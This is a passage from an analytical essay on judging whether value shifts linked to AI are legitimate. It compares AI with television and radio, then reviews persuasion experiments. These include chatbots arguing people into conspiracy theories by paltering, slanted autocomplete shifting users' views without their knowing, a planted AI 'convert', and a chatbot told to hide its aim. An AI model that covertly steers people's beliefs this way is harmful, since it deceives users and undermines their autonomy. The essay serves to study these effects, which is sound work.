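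People seem to judge the novelas' influence mostly by the values it produced. If Globo's heroines had all had six children and births had risen by half a point, many of the people who now welcome the novelas' effect would probably call the result propaganda from a network close to a dictatorship, even though the method and the owner would have been the same. The example is plausible, because the military government wanted to populate remote regions and for a time banned advertising for contraceptives.

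This weakens the parity argument considerably. People can properly judge the Rwandan case by its results, since nobody with a defensible view of ethics disputes that genocide is a harm. Family size is disputed, so the earlier argument for a process test applies there. People can approve of smaller families without approving of how Globo brought them about. A Brazilian woman may be glad she stopped at two children and still think a single network should never have had such influence over her.

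### Whether people's acceptance of the past counts for much

People may also accept a media-driven change because the change itself shaped their values. If novelas taught women to want small families, those women will approve of small families, and so will the children who grew up in them. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the influence was fair.

Defenders of the parity argument can reasonably reply that schooling also lowers fertility, and that educated women also tend to approve of the lives it led them to. If approval of a change counted for nothing whenever the change had helped to produce it, nobody could defend universal education by pointing to people who are glad they had it.

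The comparison with schooling is weaker than the matching numbers suggest, though. Schooling usually gives people some means of questioning what they learn, including what they learn at school. Globo's effect was strongest among poorer and less educated households. La Ferrara and colleagues, quoted in Conversable Economist, attribute this to these households' lack of written information and of friends with small families. These viewers were least able to check what they saw, so their later approval deserves less weight than that of someone who had other sources and agreed anyway.

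When a medium reaches people at different times, researchers also have a partial remedy that is not available for most changes in values. While Globo was still spreading, researchers could have described its effects to women who did not yet receive it and asked for their opinions, which the novelas could not have produced. Researchers studying AI can do the same with people who do not use it, as long as enough of them remain. Even so, any test that relies on asking people, whatever the medium, has the problem that the change itself may produce their approval.

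### Whether AI differs in kind

The parity argument could also fail because AI is unlike a broadcaster. It converses and can tailor its message to each person, a few companies supply most of it, and it might one day produce and spread culture without people.

Globo broadcast the same novela episode to everyone, and a viewer who disagreed with the heroine could only stop watching. An AI assistant can respond to one woman's particular reason for wanting a third child, but she can also object, ask for the other side or demand evidence. This counts in AI's favour on a process test, but only to a limited extent, because her objection changes only her own conversation and the system keeps the same leaning with everyone else. Participants in the dilemma study could also object, and their priorities still shifted.

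The evidence that conversation and tailoring make AI more persuasive is mixed. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four kinds of AI-written political persuasion, some fitted to the reader's traits and beliefs and some interactive. All four changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor interaction did much better than a single generic message. The newsletter article *Believe Me* describes a study by researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics, in which AI systems were more persuasive than humans unless limited to human length and speed. This suggests that AI may owe some of its advantage to volume, which would make it a stronger persuader than television but not a different kind of persuader. Both studies measured attitudes, and neither provides much evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

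Privacy is a clearer difference. Research on earlier media depended on everyone being able to see what a channel had broadcast. La Ferrara and colleagues could code 115 novelas character by character, Martin and Yurukoglu measured the slant of cable news from transcripts, and historians of Rwanda had tapes of RTLM. Critics could also complain about last night's episode to people who had watched it. Nobody outside the companies has an equivalent record of what chatbots told millions of people in private. This would matter even if a chatbot were no more persuasive than a novela, because people cannot argue about an influence they cannot see. A developer could partly close this gap by letting independent researchers study large samples of conversations with users' identities removed.

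Concentration is a poor way to distinguish AI from broadcasting. When La Ferrara and colleagues wrote, eight families or groups controlled Brazil's television concessions, and Globo had a virtual monopoly on novelas. In the United States, Martin and Yurukoglu calculated that the cable news channels could influence elections far more if a single owner controlled them all. They also found that Fox stood well to the right of the position that would have won it the most viewers, so its slant was not simply what the market demanded. Competition seems to have helped, since DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. In Rwanda, where radio was most people's only source of news, one of the two national stations was largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide. People who point out that broadcasting was also concentrated are right, but this history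 suggests that concentration was dangerous then as well. AI may also extend the problem, since no Brazilian network could determine what people in sixty other countries talked about each evening.

The most far-reaching difference between AI and earlier media is that AI could eventually replace people in making, spreading and tracking ideas. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technology had enormous effects on culture. The printing press changed how ideas spread, video cameras changed how people made them, and web analytics changed how people tracked them. But humans "remained indispensable" in all these roles.

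Rwanda shows how much a broadcaster used to depend on people. By Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, the radio station RTLM added about 6,000 members to the militias in villages that could hear it and about 16,000 through its effects on neighbouring villages. The likeliest explanation is that the station won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. If more of those leaders had refused, fewer people would have killed. An AI system that could talk to every villager directly would not need them. Rwanda is also a warning against relying on the people who pass on a message to act decently, because here they made matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that dependence on people limits the damage.

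A defender of parity can answer that this describes a future, not the shift being judged. People who came to value personal freedom after talking to chatbots hold that value themselves and discuss it with their families, act on it or drop it, so humans still pass on the culture. This is a fair answer for now, but the line between human and machine transmission is not sharp, because AI already suggests phrases to writers and algorithms already choose much of what people see. The judge can look at how much of the particular shift passed from person to person. If users persuaded friends who do not use AI, and the value survived those arguments, the change resembles earlier ones. If the value appears only among users and fades when they stop using AI, or if machines wrote, chose and delivered most of the material that spread it, television is a poor precedent.

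### Sound and unsound uses of the past

The precedents give some idea of how much a powerful medium has changed, though their shares describe very different things. Globo accounts for about 7% of the fall in Brazilian fertility and RTLM for about 10% of participation in the Rwandan violence. Spread over the whole United States, the original Fox estimate comes to between 0.15 and 0.2 points, or about 5% of the 3.5-point swing to the Republicans between 1996 and 2000. If a study traced a third of a national change in values to chatbots, that share would be more than three times as large as any of these, and the finding would deserve both closer checking and more concern.

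A small change across a whole population can hide a strong effect on the people a medium reaches. Suppose AI use raised the proportion of a population that ranks personal freedom above family loyalty by 1 point. If only 20% of people used AI, and half of those already put freedom first, the whole change came from the remaining 10% of the population. AI would have changed the minds of one in ten of the people it could have persuaded. DellaVigna and Kaplan made the same kind of calculation for Fox and found that the channel had won over between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers, depending on how they counted the audience. Fox's estimated effect also grew from half a point in 2000 to more than 6 points in 2008, so a small effect at first does not rule out a much larger one later.

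Comparing AI with earlier media also helps expose double standards. A critic who condemns an AI-linked shift because nobody consented to it has to condemn the influence of Globo's novelas on the same ground, or admit that the real complaint is something else, such as the privacy of the conversations or the reach of a few companies. Defenders who excuse a slanted assistant because the novelas were slanted too should say whether they would still excuse the assistant if it pushed people towards large families and obedience. Consistency does not always favour AI, because someone who applies the same standard to both may decide that people were too easy on television.

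Earlier media-driven changes do not by themselves justify an AI-linked shift. People never left broadcasters entirely alone, even where they liked the programmes. The US communications regulator allowed Comcast to merge with NBC Universal in 2010 only on condition that Comcast took steps to promote independent news services, and an international tribunal convicted RTLM's founders of instigating genocide. People therefore accepted media influence under rules, and anyone who cites that history to defend AI developers would have to accept rules for them as well. Nor is it enough that an earlier medium changed people without their consent, since that is true of both RTLM and the novelas. A precedent can help to justify an AI-linked shift only if its defender names the feature that the two cases share and shows that people had good reason to accept that feature, whatever they thought of the result.

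## Test whether arguments or mere exposure moved people

A shift traced to AI could be like the change in people's views on smoking, which happened because of the evidence. But people might also have changed because they kept encountering the same phrase, because a default favoured one answer, or because a chatbot stated its opinion with confidence. A change is argument-driven if it depends on the reasons and evidence people received, and exposure-driven if it comes from repetition, defaults, wording or a stated stance, even if reasons accompanied them.

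A man choosing between a job abroad and staying near his ageing parents decides to go after his assistant points out that the salary would pay for a carer. If he would also have gone after talking to an assistant that merely kept approving of the job, the argument about the carer made no difference, even if he gives it as his reason. Nobody can rerun his decision, but researchers can randomly give thousands of people versions of a conversation that differ in one respect and compare the results.

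### Remove the reasons and keep the stance

Much of the evidence that arguments change people's minds comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had never heard good enough evidence against their own version of the theory, whereas influential theories in psychology hold that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. A control group talked to the model about something else. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

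The figures behind this result have since changed. In 2026 *Science*, which published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice of possible problems that the editors are still examining. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article and the analysis code applied different screening rules, and that an error in merging files added stray rows to the public dataset. The original article counted 2,190 participants. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second after screening, of whom 2,044 have complete measurements of belief. The estimate is still about 20%, and the effect is still present after two months. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist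 Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

The people whose belief fell had also spent time with an attentive chatbot that plainly disagreed with them, and that alone might have moved them. *Just the facts* reports a later experiment, with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, that separated the effect of the evidence from these other influences. The chatbot still reduced belief when researchers told people that it was trying to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

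Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, also found that among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, a conversation in which the AI checked the person's own claim lowered their confidence in it more than just stating that the claim was wrong.

Removing the evidence changes other things too, though. A conversation without counterevidence is probably vaguer and may make the chatbot seem less knowledgeable, and a one-line statement takes only seconds to read. Some of the effect that seems to come from evidence could therefore come from length, detail or apparent expertise. Each version in the eight-way experiment also had only about 160 participants on average, which is enough to show that a large effect has disappeared but too few to rule out a small one, and a small effect matters when hundreds of millions of people talk to the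 same few systems.

Conspiracy theories are also a favourable case for argument because they are factual claims, so evidence bears on them directly. Someone who believes that a government staged an attack has usually heard many times that it did not, so hearing another denial without evidence gives them nothing new. However, a person who has never thought hard about whether family loyalty should outweigh personal freedom may be much easier to move by stating a position without arguing for it.

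To test a value shift this way, researchers would want at least four groups. One talks to the assistant as it is, one hears its stance without its reasons, one hears the reasons without any stance, and one talks about something else. The results may not divide neatly. Suppose the normal assistant moves people 6 points from loyalty towards freedom on a 100-point scale, the stance alone moves them 4 points, and the reasons alone move them 3. The parts add up to more than the whole because the two routes overlap, so it would be wrong to report that argument explains half of the shift and exposure the other half. The judge can say that people would have moved by 4 points without hearing a single reason. (Whether they moved because the stance was an AI's, or would have moved as far for a human speaker, takes other experiments.)

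### Vary the number of facts

Researchers can also keep the reasons in and vary how many there are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 76,977 UK adults, who each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a set position and gave it one of eight strategies at random. One strategy was to rely on facts and evidence, while others were to use stories, to reframe the position in terms of the listener's morals, or just to be as persuasive as possible.

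Telling the model to use facts worked best, moving people 10.6 percentage points towards its position, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to recast the position in moral terms did worse than either. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

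This is good evidence that information moves people, but the researchers randomised the instruction, not the number of claims. A model that relies on facts might also sound more expert or leave the person less room to reply, and either could change opinions. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an uncertainty interval of 0.05 to 0.99.

The instruction to use facts also made the claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under a different instruction, but the share that were accurate was 62% rather than 78%. By a rough calculation, people heard about 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims under the fact instruction, compared with about 8 and 2 otherwise. Among the combinations of model, training and instruction that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues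 found most persuasive, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

People seem to have responded to how much the model told them, with little regard to whether it was true. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But their statistical analysis supports the same conclusion. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones had any additional effect.

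### Why many facts are not the same as good reasons

People who respond to good reasons should respond differently when the reasons are bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by running the debunking experiment in both directions. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In three of their four experiments the AI was a version of GPT-4o, and an automated fact-checker rated its claims. Belief changes are in points on a 0–100 scale.

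| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing for | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 26.5% | 12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 22.8% | 12.9 | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 5.9% | 11.0 | 4.0% |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, so people who followed good reasons should have moved much further away from the theories than toward them. With the first two versions, they moved almost equally in both directions. They also rated the AI that argued for the theories as more informative than the one that argued against them, with stronger arguments and no more bias. The largest shifts were somewhat more likely to be toward the truth. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of the people whom the AI argued out of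 a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those whom it argued into one.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut its ability to spread the theories by roughly two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. Models also differ without that instruction. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Anyone judging a shift in values therefore needs results for the systems that people in the population used.

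In the last row of the table, the model made very few false claims and belief in the theories still rose, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by fact-checking. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the rise to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, for example by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. They conclude that the truth of each claim may be only a weak guide to the truth of the conclusion.

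Selected facts can mislead people even when every fact is true. Suppose forty facts bear on a question, twenty on each side, and each should multiply the odds in favour of its side by 1.2. All forty together leave the odds even. Someone who hears only the twenty on one side, and takes them for a fair sample, multiplies the odds by 1.2 twenty times, which gives about 38 to 1, or 97% confidence. Their only mistake is assuming that the sample is fair. If they knew that the speaker could as easily have produced twenty facts for the other side, hearing these twenty should not change their odds.

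Fact-checking cannot catch every way an assistant might shift someone's values. The man might hear that the job pays well, that flights home are cheap and that his sister lives near their parents. All of this could be true without settling how much his parents' loneliness should count. He still has to decide which consequences of going or staying matter more, and an assistant that lists ten facts about one side may make that side seem more important just by giving him more to think about.

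Researchers can test whether a shift depended on what the AI left out by giving people the strongest true points it omitted and then measuring their views again. If the shift survives, people had grounds for it that stand up to the other side. If it disappears, it depended on the omission, unless people swung back only because they heard the other side more recently. A slanted choice of omitted points would also slant the result, so advocates of each value should probably write the points for their own side.

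### Look for change that the arguments do not explain

The effect of exposure is easiest to see when the AI is not arguing with anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favored one side. Its suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

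Several of the same researchers then ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) found that people's attitudes moved towards the position of a slanted autocomplete tool. In the first experiment, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept, and others read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without the tool. People who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. They also moved further than those who had read the list. About 30% of the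 people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted as well.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the slanted tool moved towards the side it favoured, and the control group did not.

The list is the important part of this design because it shows the effect of similar reasons without the tool, whereas removing reasons shows only the effect of a stance without them. The tool moved people further than the list did, so the content of the suggestions cannot account for the whole change. The rest of the change is not necessarily irrational. Williams-Ceci, whom Dolan quotes, suggests that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or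 have the suggested points more readily in mind. The last of these is close to being persuaded by a one-sided list, and people may think harder about a point when writing an essay than when skimming it. The 30% who accepted no suggestions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they chose to refuse and may differ from the average person who wrote unaided.

The apparent reactions of others can also move people. In an experiment on healthy eating with 480 people, Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had one AI urge participants to improve their habits. In some versions a second AI, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener. Yuu began with doubts, then either changed its mind in the third exchange or stayed unconvinced. People changed their attitudes more when Yuu changed its mind than when Yuu was absent, and most if they had chatted with it beforehand about everyday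 habits. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, people changed less.

Yuu agreed only because the researchers switched its instructions at a fixed point in the conversation. People often have good reason to take note when another listener changes their mind, since that listener may have spotted something, but Yuu had not. Anyone who judged the conversation only by the persuader's arguments would miss this influence, so a verdict should also consider who else appeared to agree. Eating well is an uncontroversial cause, and people might resist a planted convert more on a divisive issue.

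AI can also change the opinions that people hear from one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI models to turn human-written texts on 13 contested topics into social media posts, or to improve existing posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the texts, in largely similar directions. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the edits favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they disfavoured. Asking the models for their opinions would not have revealed all of this, because they gave favourable answers about atheism when asked directly but still tended to edit posts away from it.

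Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to work out how such edits could spread. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of the view they started with and the posts they see from others, and the AI edits every post on the way. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives a weight of 0.2 to their starting view and 0.8 to other people's posts. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80, so one edit turns a 50 into a 53. Opinions stop moving at the value x that satisfies

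x = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 80),

which is about 58.6. An edit of 3 points has become a shift of nearly 9, because people repeat a slightly edited opinion and the AI edits it again.

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how AI changes posts and modelled how people would respond, so no real person's opinion changed in this calculation or in their simulations on social network data. Their model also assumes that exposure moves people, since the simulated people average the opinions around them and never weigh reasons. It shows how far small edits could spread if people behave like that.

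*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people in the UK wrote a paragraph on a political issue and an AI produced its own version, which the writer could edit until it reflected their view. Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, thought the writers sounded more extreme and more confident in the AI versions. The AI versions also persuaded readers more, by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. This advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and it was not significant where the AI had changed that impression little.

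Readers rated the AI versions 23 points higher for informativeness and 8 points higher for confidence, so they may have responded to extra reasons or to a surer tone. When Röttger and colleagues selected AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's own stance, those paragraphs also lost some of the gains in clarity and confidence. An experimenter who changes the reasons in ordinary prose usually changes the style too, and vice versa.

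### Ask what people noticed, then warn or correct them

People's own accounts don't reliably show whether arguments or mere exposure changed their views. Most people who used the slanted autocomplete thought it reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. Such unawareness is not a reliable sign of mere exposure, because people often forget where they picked up a good argument. A clear memory of the arguments is not a reliable sign that they caused the change either, since people generally like to think that evidence changed their minds. In *Just the facts*, people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, but people whom an AI had argued into conspiracy theories also praised its arguments.

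Unawareness matters more for the separate question of whether the influence was fair. Exposure can be legitimate, as it was for the Polish migrants in Britain. But migrants know that they have moved to another country, while most users of the autocomplete did not know that it favored one side.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some users about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, although in principle a warning lets people discount a slant. Röttger and colleagues had writers acknowledge a notice about the distortions that AI tends to introduce, such as making their opinions seem more extreme. With the notice, writers edited no more often and liked the AI's version just as much.

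Yet the debunking chatbot also kept its effect when people knew it was meant to change their minds, which fits the view that its evidence persuaded them. A sound argument is no worse when its source has an agenda, so learning of the agenda should not undo its effect. But learning that writing suggestions are slanted might not undo their effect either, because they may influence people through a process people cannot switch off. A warning that changes nothing is therefore compatible with both persuasion by argument and influence through exposure. A warning that reduced the effect would be more informative, because it would show that people had been relying on trust in the source.

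Correcting particular claims is a sharper test. After an AI had argued people into a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told them that the AI had misled them and had a second conversation rebut its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. People dropped the belief when they learned that the claims behind it were false, as they should if those claims had persuaded them. The fall below the starting level suggests that something else also lowered belief. The correction came from another persuasive AI, minutes later, and some people may have been annoyed at being deceived. With autocomplete there may be nothing to correct, because a suggestion can favor one side without containing a false claim.

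### Follow up later, and watch what people do

The debunking effect lasted at least two months. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects. How long a change lasts is very little evidence of what produced it. Someone who has understood a reason can keep using it, but people also remember advertising jingles for decades, and someone who has written a slanted essay may go on defending it. The effect of facts can also fade. In the largest of these studies, they lost more than half of their effect within a month.

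An influence that fades can still be harmful if people keep using the system. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later. The total after each conversation would rise towards 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, and level off. Three months after the last conversation, only about 1 point would remain. A survey of people who talk to chatbots every month would find a large shift, most of which would vanish if they stopped. Real effects may build up quite differently over hundreds of conversations, and there is no way to tell from the experiments.

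*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in attitudes with changes in behaviour, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. An AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, with their own name and email address. This raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but learning had no clear relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero). Of the eight strategies compared, telling the AI to use facts about the issue changed attitudes most and raised signing least, though still by 16 points.

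These correlations compare 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a fairly strong link between learning and signing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that information may win over doubters, while supporters need prompting to sign. This is still plausible, because attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and signing rose mostly among people who already had.

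This test matters when the evidence for a value shift includes behaviour, such as more young people moving away from their parents. An AI might have given them reasons that led them to rank freedom above loyalty. Or they might have ranked freedom first all along, and the AI might have prompted them to move without changing their values.

What people are willing to say in public can also differ from what they believe. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After an AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by no more than 9 points with any model, although belief moved about as far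 as it did when the AI argued against the theory. The posts were hypothetical, but they suggest that some beliefs an AI instils would not spread far, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public.

### From an attitude after minutes to a value after years

Nearly all of these experiments measure paid participants' factual beliefs or attitudes, usually within minutes of a single session. A shift in values attributed to AI may have taken ten years. The dilemma study by Rahman and colleagues did measure values, but the effect had almost disappeared by the next round.

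The gap could lead the experiments to overstate or understate how much an assistant shifts values. Someone's opinion of standardised tests can move half a point without anything else about them changing, and a value that governs many opinions may be much harder to shift. But few people debate loyalty against freedom with a chatbot. They ask about a wedding, a job offer, a row with a brother or where to spend the holidays, and an assistant could lean slightly the same way each time. A single-session experiment cannot detect a change that builds up over thousands of such conversations, none of which contains an argument about values.

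Longer experiments would close part of the gap. Researchers could recruit people who hardly use AI and assign them for six months to the normal assistant, a version that states its stance without reasons, or one that must give the best case for each side. They would measure participants' values before, during and well after the six months. The study would be expensive, and recruitment would soon become difficult as more people use AI. Six months is also much shorter than ten years.

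If reasons moved people, then among those who used AI equally often, the ones who heard better reasons should have changed more. If change depended on hours of use and not on the quality of the reasons, exposure is the likelier explanation. Independent judges from different sides of the dispute would have to rate the reasons without knowing which way each user had moved. Systems that give better reasons also tend to be more fluent, so researchers should compare versions of the same assistant, such as those before and after an update that changed how often it gave reasons.

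## Compare the AI with human persuaders under matched conditions

Suppose the man who left for the job abroad had heard about paying for a carer from his aunt instead of his assistant, in the same words, and had made the same decision. Most people would say he changed his mind in the ordinary way, and it is hard to see why the remark should become suspect because a machine made it. In a source-matched comparison, researchers apply this idea to thousands of people, comparing AI and human persuaders while holding some part of the persuasion equal. If both move people equally far, the shift looks like ordinary persuasion. If the AI moves them further, the difference needs explaining.

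When an AI and a human persuade people equally well, the meaning of that result depends on what the researchers held equal. They can show everyone the same words and vary only the named author, which tests whether people respond differently when they think a machine wrote the text. They can have both persuaders make the same points, or the same number of points. They can also have both write at the same speed and length, which tests whether an AI's advantage comes from an ability that no human has. Most experiments do only one of these.

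### The same words under another name

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing. Overall, the messages moved views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human one, but the uncertainty interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The researchers planned the study to detect a gap of 3 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

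Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, did the same with live conversation. They asked 955 people to discuss a conspiracy theory, or another belief that experts reject, with GPT-4o, telling them their partner was either an AI or an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. The disguise only partly worked. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

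One later experiment points the other way. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot, and told some of them that their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Those people's confidence in the theory fell 5.88 points more than that of people who knew they were talking to an AI, and they also thought their partner more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the human-label group more trusting than the AI-label group, although the excluded people had started with similar beliefs. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have grown warier of chatbots, especially on health topics.

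None of these experiments found that people moved further because they thought a machine was speaking, which counts against a common suspicion about AI-linked shifts, at least where the AI argues its case. The result is also what one would expect if the content persuaded people, since an argument about student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The source matters more for a picture, which is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels lowered belief in what AI-generated images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 of a standard deviation in two experiments.

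Most people also learn nothing new from an AI label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. In every group, 98–99% of people knew they were talking to an AI, and the chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its aim, and their views shifted by only 6.3 points. About half the effect therefore depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was trying to do.

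DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found something similar with 2,144 Americans. Participants who read a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued back more, so ChatGPT corrected their misconceptions about economics 28% less.

The debunking chatbot kept its effect when people knew its aim, so perhaps people in the British experiment were reacting to the concealment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell from their results. In a matched comparison, people should know as much about the human's purpose as about the AI's. A canvasser's clipboard and charity logo show a purpose before the conversation starts, while an assistant that leans one way gives no such notice. Changing the label at the top of the screen from "AI" to "human"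 doesn't test the effect of that difference.

### AI against people who were trying to win

The label experiments all used text written by an AI, so they show that people would accept those words from a human, but not that any human would have written them. Boissin and colleagues say that an expert who assembled the same facts should be equally persuasive, but that most people probably couldn't assemble them. Testing these claims requires human persuaders who write their own arguments.

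*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared AI and human persuaders and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. But many of the humans in those studies had little reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with quiz takers who earned money for correct answers, and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 3.5 percentage points more often than a human's when it argued for the right answer, and 10.3 points more often when it argued for the wrong one.

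This quiz did not match the persuaders on delivery. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, apparently because people caught it arguing for answers they knew to be wrong.

The largest comparison so far, described in the newsletter article *Believe Me*, is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody was told whether their partner was human, so a label could not favour either side.

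The researchers gave the humans a good deal of help. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the best amateurs. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies and were paid to research them. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

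| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Lead of the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 4.6 comes from a model that pools three experiments. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points, which is the right comparison for the 4.1 after coaching. The debaters themselves improved by about 1 point, which could have been chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

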